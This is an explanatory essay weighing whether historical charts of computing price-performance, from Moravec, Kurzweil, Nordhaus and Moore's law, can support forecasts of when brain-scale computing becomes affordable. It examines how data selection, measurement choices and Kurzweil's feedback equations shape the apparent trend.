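# Can the exponential trend in computing price-performance be trusted when each data point is a separate engineering effort?

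## The computing price curve and the objection to it

The price-performance of computing is how much computation per second a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys. It rose throughout the twentieth century, from mechanical calculators through electrical relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. Several researchers have charted this rise, and AI forecasters have extended their charts to estimate when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become cheap. Critics doubt that such a curve is of much use for predicting future progress, because the machines on it came from different teams using different technologies.

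### What the charts plot

Each dot on a typical chart represents one machine. Its horizontal position shows the machine's date, and its height shows how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy at that machine's price. A computer that cost $1 million and performed a million calculations per second would have a height of 1,000.

The vertical axis is logarithmic, so moving up by the same distance always multiplies the value by the same factor. The step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 1 million to 10 million. On an ordinary axis, the last few years would take up most of the chart's height and the earlier years would look like a flat line along the bottom.

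A quantity's doubling time is the time it takes to double. Under exponential growth, the doubling time stays constant, so the quantity forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The table shows an imaginary series that starts at 1,000 calculations per second and doubles every two years.

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Gain since the row above | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
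| 0 | 1,000 | – | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 32,000 | 16,000 | 4.5 |

The gains in the third column keep growing, while the logarithm rises by the same 0.3 with each doubling. In general, if price-performance starts at P₀ and doubles every T years, its logarithm after t years is log P₀ + 0.301 × t/T. Plotted against t, this is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes it steeper.

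The logarithmic scale also makes the fit look closer than it is. On a chart that spans fifteen powers of ten, a machine with a tenth of the price-performance given by the trend line sits only a fifteenth of the chart's height below it. With a two-year doubling time, that gap equals almost seven years of progress.

Three data sets come up most often. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, plotted 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, plotted 49 "famous" calculators and computers, beginning with the machines of the 1890 United States census. The economist William Nordhaus plotted the inverse quantity, the cost of a standard amount of computing adjusted for consumer prices, so his trend slopes downward. *Trends in the cost of computing*, by the AI forecasting research group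 AI Impacts, reproduces his graph and warns that the vertical axis appears mislabelled, with values about seven orders of magnitude away from those in other sources. Such an error would shift the whole line up or down without changing its slope, but it would make the graph unusable for estimating when computing reaches a given price.

"Nearly straight" is a loose description of these charts, which bend upward even on a logarithmic scale. Moravec put the gain at about a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, so the doubling time fell from roughly four years to two. Kurzweil found a doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Growth with a shortening doubling time is superexponential, so anyone who extends the trend has to decide whether to continue the bend or extend the most recent stretch in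 a straight line.

### Moore's law and its five points

The original "Moore's law" was narrower than the price-performance curve that people often call by that name. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Gordon Moore (1965) tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. Adding components to a chip lowers the cost of each one until so many chips come out faulty that the cost rises again. The cheapest number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore projected that it would be 65,000 in 1975.

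Price-performance can rise even when the number of components per chip stays the same. Kurzweil preferred to measure speed per unit cost because it also captures better computer design, such as starting one instruction before the previous one has finished. This measure also applies to machines without chips, so, unlike components per chip, it can be charted from the nineteenth century onward.

Moore had very little data. David Laws (2015), in *Moore's Law@50*, counts five points on the 1965 graph. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts only four, because the 1959 point is a single transistor that predates the integrated circuit. Fairchild made all five devices, but for decades nobody outside the company knew which ones they were. Laws, a curator at the Computer History Museum, identified them from a 1967 photograph and a torn sheet of Moore's notepaper. EEJournal's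 *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives the component counts as 1 for the transistor and 7, 18, 34 and 58 for the chips of 1962 to 1965, with some doubt about which chip stood for 1963.

Growth from 7 to 58 in three years is almost exactly three doublings, so Moore's summary was fair. But the count grew by factors of 2.6, 1.9 and 1.7 in successive years, so a reader in 1965 looking for a slowdown could have found one. Growth by a factor of 1.7 a year for another decade would have given about 12,000 components in 1975 instead of 65,000.

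Moore gave engineering reasons for his projection. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch of silicon at the precision manufacturers had already reached. He also argued that heat would be manageable and that better yields needed engineering effort but no new science. According to Laws, Moore reported in 1975 that the projection had held because of advances in manufacturing and circuit design, and then lengthened the expected doubling time from one year to two. A forecast from five data points at one company had held for ten years, which is evidence against the claim that such extrapolations are worthless. But extending the original rate for another ten years would have predicted 32 times as many components by 1985 as Moore's revised rate did.

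### How forecasters used the curve

To predict when brain-scale computing will become affordable, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, a price that counts as affordable, and a price-performance curve to extend until that price buys that much computation. Moravec and Kurzweil both chose $1,000 as the price.

Moravec based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, which he expected home computers to reach before 2030. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 ×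 10¹⁶ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He nevertheless predicted an earlier date, around 2023, partly because he assumed that circuits built for brain-like calculation would be at least 100 times cheaper to run than ordinary ones. He extended the same curve to the combined capacity of all human brains, which he expected $1,000 to buy around 2049.

Kurzweil called sufficient computing power necessary but not sufficient for human-level machines. Moravec thought computing power set the pace of AI research. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) challenged that view in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, arguing that many branches of the field might instead lack knowledge. Still, AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* says that the trend is commonly used to predict when hardware for an AI mind will be cheap. It puts the long-run growth in price-performance at a factor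 of ten roughly every four years, a doubling time of about 1.2 years, and says that a main way such predictions could fail is if growth departs from that path.

These dates depend more on the doubling time than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec wrote that $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in 1990. Reaching his brain estimate of 100 million MIPS at that price takes between 26 and 27 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace he saw in the late 1990s, the date is 2017. At one every 18 months, his figure for the 1980s, it is 2030, and at one every two years, his figure for the decades after the war, it is 2043. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, commenting on Moravec's paper, offered an estimate 100 times larger, which would delay the date by less than seven years with yearly doubling.

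### The objection

If the slope carries that much weight, a forecaster needs some reason to think it will persist. The objection is that the chart supplies none:

1. Each point on the curve is a separate project. A particular team built that machine with the technology, money and customers of its own time.
2. Someone chose the curve after the machines existed, and could have drawn a different curve through the same points.
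3. Nothing links one point to the next. The success of one project does not oblige a later one to reach any particular level.
4. The line therefore gives no reason to expect that the next machine will fall on it.

The four steps of the objection combine complaints that several people made separately, and no single author appears to have set them all out together. One premise comes from Kurzweil, the best-known defender of the trend. He wrote that every point on such curves represents "an intense human drama of innovation and competition", and he found it remarkable that such chaotic processes yield smooth trends. A sceptic can accept his description and still ask whether the smoothness is real.

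The computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected to smooth histories of progress. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he described the history of science as a series of bursts separated by long pauses, and said that physics had one around 1900 and had not yet had another. He accepted that computers were getting bigger and faster, so his doubt bears more on Kurzweil's wider story of acceleration than on the price curve itself. *Moore's Law*, an essay on the website Edge, comes closer to objecting to curves. It blames the simplicity of Moore's curve for a habit of seeing the digital era as a single straight story.

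People who work with these data often try out different curves after the fact, and they are open about it. Sandberg tried to fit Moravec's numbers to a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date, and concluded that they were "just superexponential". The choice of curve can change a forecast enormously. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post, adds a 2023 graphics card to Kurzweil's chart and compares two extensions to 2030. A plain exponential gives roughly a tenfold improvement, while a curve that keeps bending upward gives roughly a thousandfold. The post's author fitted the bending curve by eye and called the numbers rough. The thousandfold figure looks generous, since the author's doubling time for 2023, 0.93 years, would yield about a 185-fold improvement over seven years if it stayed fixed, though that is still far more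 than tenfold. One commenter asked whether there was any theoretical reason to choose such a curve, and the author's case rested mainly on how long the trend had lasted.

### Two claims in one

The objection makes two claims, one about the choice of curve and one about the independence of the projects. The claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

If every team started from the previous team's machine and improved it as much as its budget allowed, the data points would depend heavily on one another. Someone charting them might still draw the wrong curve or leave out machines that didn't fit it. To check for these errors, one can add the missing machines, change the measure of performance, or fit several different curves and see which best predicts later data.

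Even if the projects are independent, the curve can give a very reliable forecast, provided something keeps the points close to it. For example, a shopkeeper whose machine fills flour bags can't use the error in one bag to predict the error in the next, but can easily predict the next bag's weight, because every bag falls close to the machine's setting. The objection therefore depends on a stronger premise than independence, which is that nothing outside the individual projects keeps their results close to the curve.

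"Separate" can also mean either that different people did the work or that the results are statistically independent. Two farms under different owners are separate businesses, but a drought ruins both harvests in the same year. Computer companies can likewise compete, keep secrets and use different designs while their results rise together. Evidence on whether the results are independent would come from the deviations from the trend line, specifically whether machines that beat the trend tend to come in runs and whether a few bad years leave the whole curve lower afterwards.

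### Three answers

Sceptics who accept the objection treat the line's regularity as an artefact of which machines were selected, how performance was measured and the way a logarithmic scale compresses variation. In their view, a forecaster who extends the line is projecting those choices into the future.

Kurzweil holds that the trend spans successive technologies. Each technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and a new one takes over when the old one slows. He counted five such technologies in the twentieth century, and Moore's law describes only the last. If he is right, the differences between the machines strengthen the case for the trend, because it continued through several complete changes in how people built computers.

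Other writers look for causes that the projects shared. *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) attributes the law's long run to coordinated action by many independent companies, and Laws calls Moore's prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. Brooks writes that rival memory chip manufacturers all knew from Moore's law when customers would expect the next size, and each planned to have samples ready by then. Moravec noticed the same pressure on computer makers after the war, when companies that fell behind the customary pace of doubling lost business. On this account, expectation of the trend helped keep each new machine close to it, and a forecast from the trend is only as reliable as the industry's ability to keep meeting the schedule.

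## The case that the line is made by the choice of data and measures

To put a 1905 Burroughs adding machine, which helped a clerk total a column of figures, on the same chart as a graphics chip that performs trillions of multiplications a second, someone has to decide what counts as a calculation, what counts as the price, and how a dollar in 1905 compares with a dollar today. The sceptic's case starts with these decisions because they change where the points fall, and so can make the line straighter.

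In *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2002) collected prices and speeds for 187 devices and explained how he converted them. His appendix gives readers enough detail to redo the arithmetic and see how far each choice moves a data point.

### From an adding machine to a graphics chip

The conversion begins with a common unit of speed. For early machines, Nordhaus adapted a formula of Moravec's:

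power = 0.05 × (6 + log₂ of memory + word length) ÷ average operation time

Memory and word length (the size of the numbers a machine handles) are measured in bits, and their sum estimates how much information one operation delivers. The average time assumes seven additions for every multiplication. The Burroughs Model 9 took 3.3 seconds to add two numbers and about 50 seconds to multiply them, which it could do only by repeated addition, so its average was 9.2 seconds. With a 30-bit word and room for a single number, the sum in brackets is about 41. This gives the machine a rating of 0.22 "units of computer power", compared with 0.25 in the appendix.

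The same formula works for the Z3, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse built from electrical relays in 1941. It scores 2.5 units.

Mainframes did more than arithmetic, so for most of them Nordhaus averaged Moravec's formula with an index by Kenneth Knight of RAND. Knight had recorded which instructions computers ran in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs, and his index also allowed for the time spent moving data in and out. On this basis the IBM 704, a 1956 mainframe, scores 94,200 units.

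Ratings for later machines come mainly from benchmarks, which are standard test programs timed on each computer. The VAX-11/780, a minicomputer, links the two scales because it is rated by convention at exactly one million units. A Dell desktop computer from 2002 scores 2.76 billion.

The list stops in 2002 and has no graphics chips. But Nordhaus rated supercomputers at 2.5 units per FLOPS (one floating-point operation, or arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point, per second). At that rate, a hypothetical graphics card with a speed of 10 trillion FLOPS would score 25 trillion units. That speed would be the card's theoretical peak, the measure AI Impacts used for recent hardware. If the card were rated by a program that reached only a fifth of the peak, it would be five times lower on the chart. Including the price of the computer that houses the card would lower it further.

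The remaining steps are to find each machine's price, convert it to 1996 dollars with a general price index, and divide.

| Machine | Year | Units of computer power | Price at the time | Price in 1996 dollars | Units per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burroughs Model 9 | 1905 | 0.25 | $359 | $5,630 | 0.044 |
| Zuse Z3 | 1941 | 2.5 | $6,500 | $58,900 | 0.043 |
| IBM 704 | 1956 | 94,200 | $2 million | $9.78 million | 9.6 |
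| Dell Dimension 4300S | 2002 | 2.76 billion | $1,110 | $998 | 2.8 billion |

The relay machine was ten times as fast as the adding machine and ten times as expensive, so these two points show no progress in price-performance over 36 years.

### How far each choice moves a point

Price-performance rose about 63 billion-fold between the Burroughs and the Dell, doubling every 2.7 years on average. Other reasonable choices of data and measures give different results.

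| Change to the method | Gain from 1905 to 2002 | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 billion | 2.7 years |
| Ignore inflation | 3.6 billion | 3.1 years |
| Include running costs | 130 billion | 2.6 years |
| Rate the adding machine by additions alone | 1 trillion | 2.4 years |

Running costs matter because a calculator needed a clerk to operate it. On the Burroughs, they made up more than four fifths of the cost of a calculation. Nordhaus included these costs in his main results, but a chart of computing per $1,000 of hardware leaves them out.

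The last row of the table comes from an inconsistency in the paper. Nordhaus describes one unit as the ability to add twenty nine-digit numbers in a second. The Burroughs did 0.3 additions a second, so by that description it should score 0.015 units, about a sixteenth of its score in the appendix. A similar problem arises where the paper switches from the old formulas to benchmarks. The VAX-11/780 should score one million units by definition, but the appendix gives it 6.4 million because that figure averages two older formulas. If the mainframes rated in the same way are equally overrated, the chart understates by a factor of six the growth between them and the machines that followed.

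These errors happen once, at a particular machine or join, but a measure that drifts a little every year can distort the trend more. Nordhaus found that computer power grew 7 percent a year faster than the machines' clock speeds, which compounds to a factor of almost 60 over six decades. He also noted that between 1992 and 2002 personal computers improved much more slowly on tests of spreadsheets and word processing than on the scientific tests he had used.

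The largest gap is between Nordhaus's prices and the US government's. By his measure, the price of computing fell 35 percent a year from 1970 to 2002, before adjustment for inflation. The official index for computers fell 12 percent a year. Over 32 years, the first rate makes computing about a million times cheaper and the second about 60 times. The official index also covers printers and storage devices, and it values a computer by its components and features instead of timing it on a task. Nordhaus thought his own approach was better and called the discrepancy "quite disturbing".

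### Prices that nobody paid

Many early computers were never for sale, so their prices have to be reconstructed. The figure for the Z3 leaves out labour, because Zuse built it himself. The original cost of his earlier Z1 is unknown, so Nordhaus used the cost of a replica in 1989 German marks. For EDSAC, a computer built at Cambridge, the best evidence puts the cost between £2,500 and $1 million, and Nordhaus chose Moravec's figure of $100,000.

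Better-documented machines have the same problem. Sources for the Harvard Mark I, a relay computer of 1944, gave costs of $200,000 and $500,000. For the CDC 6600, a very fast mainframe of 1964, Knight reported $1 million and another survey reported $7 million to $8 million. Performance estimates for early machines also differed by up to a factor of three.

Even a sevenfold disagreement is hard to see on the logarithmic scale, which helps both defenders and sceptics of the trend. Rough data can still reveal a very large change, but they can't show that the machines lay close to a line, because many of the points aren't known to within a factor of five.

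### Which machines get a point

Kurzweil described the machines on his list as famous, and slow, expensive computers seldom become famous. Nordhaus used devices whose price and speed he could find, which favours those that somebody sold or wrote about. He left recent supercomputers out of his calculations. One of them, IBM's $50 million Blue Horizon, cost about ten times as much per calculation as IBM's personal computers, so it would have been about a factor of ten off the line.

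A Wikipedia table that AI Impacts examined is even more selective. For recent years, each row gives the cheapest hardware able to perform a billion floating-point operations a second, so the table omits machines that didn't set a record.

Moore selected his points too. His 1975 graph of chip complexity has no points between 1965 and 1968 because, he later explained, hardly any product of those years came near the limit of what manufacturers could achieve. In a 1979 paper he plotted Intel's recent chips against that limit, and most were 10 to 1,000 times below it.

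Leaving out failures does little harm if the question is what the best machine on sale will offer, since a bad computer doesn't make a good one more expensive. Comparing a typical machine at one date with a record holder at another can distort the trend, however. In 1956, the Swiss ERMETH offered 0.46 units per $1,000 and the Japanese ETL Mark III offered 99, a 215-fold difference, partly because the Japanese price covers components but not the researchers' wages. A line to the 2002 Dell gives a doubling time of 1.4 years if it starts from the ERMETH and 1.9 years if it starts from the ETL Mark III. The choice of starting point can therefore change the slope by about a third, even with two machines so far apart in price-performance.

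Chart makers also choose when to move from one kind of hardware to another. AI Impacts noted that the Wikipedia table switches to graphics chips in its later years and that its trend stays fairly steady. A 2014 data set by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber appears to include only ordinary processors and declines sharply at the end.

### Data sets that share machines

Several data sets give similar growth rates, but this confirms the trend less strongly than it would if they all came from separate sources. AI Impacts compared four data sets and found that two of them rest largely on Moravec's. One is Nordhaus's, and the other is Muehlhauser and Rieber's, which extends an earlier collection that Koh and Magee took mostly from Moravec.

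About half the power ratings in Nordhaus's appendix are coded as Moravec's own, unchanged. This is awkward, because Nordhaus complained that Moravec's data had little documentation and contained errors, and set out to verify them. In one note, he calls a cost "highly suspect" only because it came from Moravec.

The best independent check comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who in 2008 used a list of processors compiled by John McCallum. AI Impacts found no sign that this list drew directly on Moravec's. In McCallum's data, instructions per second per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. In the two data sets descended from Moravec's, the tenfold increase has come about every 5 years since the 1940s. McCallum's data therefore confirm the rapid growth but suggest a slightly slower rate, with a doubling every 1.7 years instead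 of 1.5. The check is not fully independent, because Nordhaus took many of his recent machines from McCallum.

The same analysis shows how much the choice of operation matters. Floating-point operations per dollar took 7.7 years to grow tenfold, while instructions per dollar took 5.6 years. If both rates held for 60 years, the two measures would differ about 800-fold. A fixed conversion rate between them, such as 2.5 units per floating-point operation, can be accurate for only part of such a period.

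The fourth data set, Wikipedia's, has different sources but adds little. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to substantiate Wikipedia's 2015 price and failed. That price was less than a tenth of the lowest AI Impacts could find elsewhere.

### Moore's law against Intel's records

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), the technology researcher Ilkka Tuomi challenged the best-known version of the trend and concluded that it "never was valid". He first separated four claims that people often confuse: that the number of components on a chip doubles regularly, that a chip's processing power doubles regularly, that a whole computer's power doubles regularly, and that the price of computing power halves at the same pace. A chip with twice as many components is not necessarily twice as fast. A computer's speed also depends on its memory, connections and software, and its price depends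 on competition.

For the component count, he used Intel's own records, which show its processors going from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. If the number had doubled every 18 months, as the popular version of the law holds, the 2000 chip would have had over 1.4 billion more transistors than it did. Doubling every two years would have given it only about 10 million more. The two end points imply a doubling time of 2.04 years, so this part of the evidence contradicts the 18-month version and supports the two-year doubling Moore forecast in 1975.

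The case is stronger for the path between the end points. Transistor counts doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after Intel introduced its 80386 family, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. Counts then rose sharply as Intel moved memory onto its processor chips. In 1998 the company sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a few months later it sold one with 19 million, with the extra transistors used for memory.

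By contrast, Tuomi found that the speed of Intel's processors, measured in instructions per second, took a little more than three years to double, and did not rise at all for about three and a half years after 1982.

He also showed how easily a point can move along the time axis. Memory chips holding 16 kilobits became available in 1976 but, judging by shipments, were probably cheapest to make around 1983. Either date is defensible, and most charts of Moore's law include no explanation of which kind they use. If the doubling time is two years, moving a point by seven years changes its position relative to the trend line by a factor of about 11.

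He collected price studies available around 1990, which found that computers of constant quality became 20 to 30 percent cheaper each year. He converted this to a halving every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times for something that grows by 20 or 30 percent a year. A price that falls by 20 percent a year halves in 37 months, and one that falls by 30 percent halves in 23. The corrected halving times are still longer than 18 months, but by less than he reported.

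Tuomi's most general objection is that computing power has no fixed definition. Benchmark designers kept revising their tests because people used computers for new things, and because manufacturers learned to write software that did well on the old tests. He therefore concluded that there is no sound basis for claiming that computing power has grown exponentially. This conclusion goes too far for simple operations such as addition, which anyone can count, but it is much more persuasive for the usefulness of a whole computer.

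### A law that kept changing

Moore's law has a reputation for accuracy partly because Moore revised it. The 1965 version concerned the chips with the cheapest components. By 1975 he was plotting the most complex chips, and he attributed their growing complexity to larger chips, finer lines and cleverer design. He lengthened the doubling time because he expected the gains from clever design to run out. In 1979 he presented the curve as a ceiling that most products didn't reach.

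Other people changed Moore's claim further. When Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reproduced the 1975 graph in magazine articles in 1977, he left out the explanation that it covered only unusually complex chips. Memory chips later became the standard example, followed by processors, and the 18-month doubling time spread in the 1980s. Tuomi recounts that by 2000 an article in *Physics Today* had printed a graph with a doubling time of about 26 months above a caption that implied 18.

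Each version of the forecast suited the industry of its day. Writers repeatedly replaced the forecast with a description of what was already happening, so the versions, taken together, look like a single forecast that had been right since 1965.

Even the success of the original ten-year forecast needs qualifying. The chip Moore used in 1975 to show he had been right was a 16,384-bit memory device. Tuomi points out that Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components and then did his calculations as if it had 64,000. Intel soon withdrew the chip from production. The forecast of 65,000 components was too high by a factor of two to four, depending on how one counts them. At one doubling a year, the industry was only one or two years behind schedule after a decade.

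Moore's law has been revised repeatedly, which weakens one argument for extending the price-performance curve, that the law has never failed. The revisions don't change the data behind the curve, such as the IBM 704's price or how fast it could add.

### Two meanings of "exponential"

Much of Tuomi's case is that the doubling time varied, so growth was not strictly exponential. But Kurzweil's own figures had the doubling time shortening over the century, so a changing rate fits his theory as long as growth speeds up.

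Three measures of computing progress all changed at varying rates, and only desktop prices show the steady acceleration that Kurzweil described. Growth in Intel's transistor counts slowed for most of the period that Tuomi studied. Quality-adjusted prices of desktop computers fell faster over time, by 18 percent a year until 1989, 34 percent a year in the next five years and 41 percent a year in the five after that. Nordhaus found that annual growth in computing per dollar was about 60 percent for two decades, fell to about 30 percent in the 1960s and 1970s, and then rose to between 70 and 80 percent.

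Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "exponential" means. Tuomi accepted that chips had advanced very quickly, and Kurzweil accepted that the rate had changed. The transistor counts are exponential if the word means only that a quantity keeps multiplying, but not if it means that the quantity doubles on schedule.

But Kurzweil and Tuomi still disagreed on two points. Kurzweil treated computing power as a single quantity that can be traced from the 1890 census machines to the present, while Tuomi denied that its definition is stable enough for that. They also disagreed about whether changes in the growth rate follow a pattern. Tuomi complained that Moore's law had survived through flexible interpretation and selective use of data, and the same complaint can be made about a curve whose doubling time can take any value.

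### Which faults could produce a false trend

Some mistakes affect every machine equally. Nordhaus wrote that he charged 10 percent interest and 20 percent depreciation a year on the price of each machine, but the capital costs in his appendix match a total charge of 20 percent. Correcting this would raise every machine's capital cost by half without changing the slope. Wrong prices for individual machines mostly add scatter, but they would change the slope if they were consistently too high in one period and too low in another.

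Whether there was a trend before 1940 depends on the choice of data. Moravec's machines show roughly a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, but the machines that Nordhaus took as typical show the cost of a calculation rising by 23 percent over the same period. Nordhaus warned that his data for these years could contain large errors, and neither result deserves much confidence when the machines are so few and their prices so uncertain. The sceptics therefore have a good case about this early part of the curve, without which the trend would not span a century.

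The case is much weaker after 1940. Among the typical machines in the same study, the cost of a calculation fell about 73 billion-fold between 1940 and 2000. Suppose three errors as large as those described above had all exaggerated this gain: a 16-fold mistake in rating early machines, a sixfold mistake at the join with the benchmarks, and a 215-fold distortion from picking convenient machines. Together they would account for a factor of about 20,000. The remaining gain would still be more than three millionfold, with a doubling time of 2.8 years instead of 1.7.

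A simpler test is to compare additions per second per dollar, without the formulas. The 1905 Burroughs and the 1978 VAX-11/780 handled numbers of nearly the same length, so their additions are comparable. The Burroughs did 0.3 additions a second and cost $5,630 in 1996 dollars, while the VAX did 2.5 million and cost $531,000. The VAX therefore did 88,000 times as many additions per second for the same money. McCallum's price for the VAX is about twice as high, which would cut the gain to about 45,000 times.

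The choice of measure affects the slope most, because small yearly differences compound. In the official price index, the computing that a dollar buys doubles every 5.4 years, compared with 1.6 years in Nordhaus's series for the same period. The 26 or 27 doublings between Moravec's $1,000 computer of 1990 and his estimate of the brain's computing power would take about 144 years at the official rate and about 43 at Nordhaus's. A forecaster who needs only raw calculations can reasonably use the faster rate, but neither rate is an obvious choice for forecasting how quickly computers become more useful, because performance on tests of office software improved more slowly than on the tests behind the curve.

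## The case that one trend runs through many technologies

Mistakes in choosing and measuring machines can't account for most of the growth in price-performance since 1940, so most of that growth must be real. Kurzweil's explanation is that each generation of machines helps people build the next. He thinks this process outlasts any particular technology, so he treats the differences between relays and transistors as evidence for the trend.

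### Five technologies on one curve

Kurzweil illustrated his five technologies with well-known machines. The first four were the electromechanical calculators used in the 1890 census, a relay machine that broke codes in the Second World War, the vacuum-tube computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election, and the transistor computers used in the first space launches. The fifth was the personal computer, built from integrated circuits, on which he dictated his essay. He calls each technology a "paradigm", meaning a method of solving a problem.

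Price-performance kept growing after computer makers switched from vacuum tubes to transistors, which work in a different way. If the growth had come from some special property of tubes, it should have stopped when engineers could no longer shrink them and keep a vacuum inside. The cause is therefore probably something that the tube makers and the transistor makers had in common.

Five technologies give four changeovers, but the first, from electromechanical machines to relays, is weak evidence. The data from before 1940 are poor, and Zuse's relay computer offered no better value than the 1905 Burroughs. If only the other three are counted, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for estimating the chance that a run of successes will continue, gives a chance of (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 80 percent, that the trend will continue through the next changeover.

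Even that figure is generous, because the rule assumes that nobody picked the example for its success, and people chart computing because it kept improving. A fair count would include the fields where no successor arrived. Car engineers, for example, don't know how to build a car that travels 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol, which is about six doublings beyond an efficient modern car.

The number of changeovers also depends on what counts as a new technology. Kurzweil would count graphics chips as one more kind of integrated circuit. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* treats them as a separate paradigm with its own S-curve, and says the trend might end in 2023 if nothing replaces them. Someone who can split or merge technologies after the fact can find a changeover wherever growth picks up.

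In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the next technology was obvious. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. The leading chips of the early 2020s were graphics processors and specialised AI chips, which are still integrated circuits. Price-performance kept rising without the change of technology he had expected to sustain it.

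### The feedback argument and its equations

Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. Later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next generation's design and built it in automated factories. In Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), a collection of laws proposed by its contributors, Kurzweil added that innovators try to improve things by multiples, so a better starting point makes each improvement larger in absolute terms.

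Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. Kurzweil answered that technology produces the main resource it needs to keep growing, because each stage supplies better tools for the next. He accepted that matter and energy limit computing, but thought it would take a couple of centuries to reach that limit.

His 2001 essay models the feedback with three variables. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. C₁ and C₂ are constants.

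V = C₁ × W

W = C₂ × ∫ V dt

The first equation makes computing power proportional to knowledge. The second makes knowledge accumulate at a rate proportional to computing power. Together they give

dV/dt = C₁C₂ × V

so V grows at a constant percentage rate, with a doubling time of 0.693 ÷ (C₁C₂). The model also needs some knowledge to start with. Kurzweil's integral begins at zero, and taken literally that would leave both knowledge and computing power at zero for ever.

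The exponential comes from the two proportionalities. If the first one is slightly wrong, the curve has a different shape:

| If computing power is proportional to | it will |
|---|---|
| the square root of knowledge | rise by the same amount each year |
| knowledge | grow exponentially |
| the square of knowledge | reach infinity at a definite date |

Kurzweil called his assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. A better circuit might double a computer's speed, and a better processor design might double it again. But if every unit of knowledge multiplied computing power by the same factor, the model would also reach infinity at a definite date, like the hyperbola that Sandberg tried and failed to fit to Moravec's numbers. On the other hand, engineers may find the easy improvements first, which would move the model towards the top row. Exponential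 growth requires these two tendencies to balance, and the essay contains no measurement of knowledge to show that they do.

The feedback is also hard to find in the early part of the curve. Adding machines did little to help engineers design relays or vacuum tubes, yet in the model the growth of knowledge depends on computing power as much in 1910 as in 2000. A broader version, in which engineers learn from earlier machines, avoids this problem but would need a different second equation, because what engineers learn from a machine need not be proportional to its speed.

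Kurzweil's data showed a shortening doubling time, which the first model can't produce. He therefore added N, the amount spent on computation, and assumed that it grows exponentially:

W = C₂ × ∫ N × V dt

The percentage growth rate of V is now C₁C₂ × N. Because N grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, so V follows a "double exponential", a form of superexponential growth.

The essay's printed solution contains a slip. It reduces to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises by equal amounts each year. The correct solution has an exponential inside the exponent, and so does the formula that Kurzweil fitted to his machines:

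calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 0.00001 in 1900, about 1 in 1950 and 2.5 billion in 2000. A t² curve with the same starting slope and the same values in 1900 and 2000 stays within a factor of three of the formula in between, but is about 35,000 times lower by 2049. On that curve, $1,000 would buy the capacity of all human brains in about 2065 instead of 2049. Data as rough as those for early computers can't distinguish the two curves, so the choice between them depends on whether the model is right.

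The model makes the growth rate proportional to spending, which can be checked against history. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, the growth rate rises 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, so spending on computation should also have risen only 3.4-fold, or 1.2 percent a year. It must have grown far more than that as computing went from census tabulators to personal computers. If spending had grown by 10 percent a year, the model's doubling time would have fallen from about four years in 1900 to less than three hours in 2000. Extra money evidently bought much less extra progress than the equation implies, perhaps because the remaining problems kept getting harder.

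Some of Kurzweil's allies describe the trend in a way that conflicts with this equation. *The Moore's Law Update* (2024), a blog post from the investment firm Future Ventures that extends the computing curve to 128 years, calls Moore's law "exogenous to the economy", meaning that economic conditions don't drive it. The post also presents Moore's law as the reason for economic growth. If the economy has no influence on the curve, spending can't accelerate it.

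In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil restated the law more simply, saying that computing gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design. His new chart shows the best price-performance achieved from 1939 to 2023. He wrote that approximate figures for earlier devices extend the trend back to at least the 1880s. He described the line as roughly straight, whereas his 2001 essay had stressed that it bent upward.

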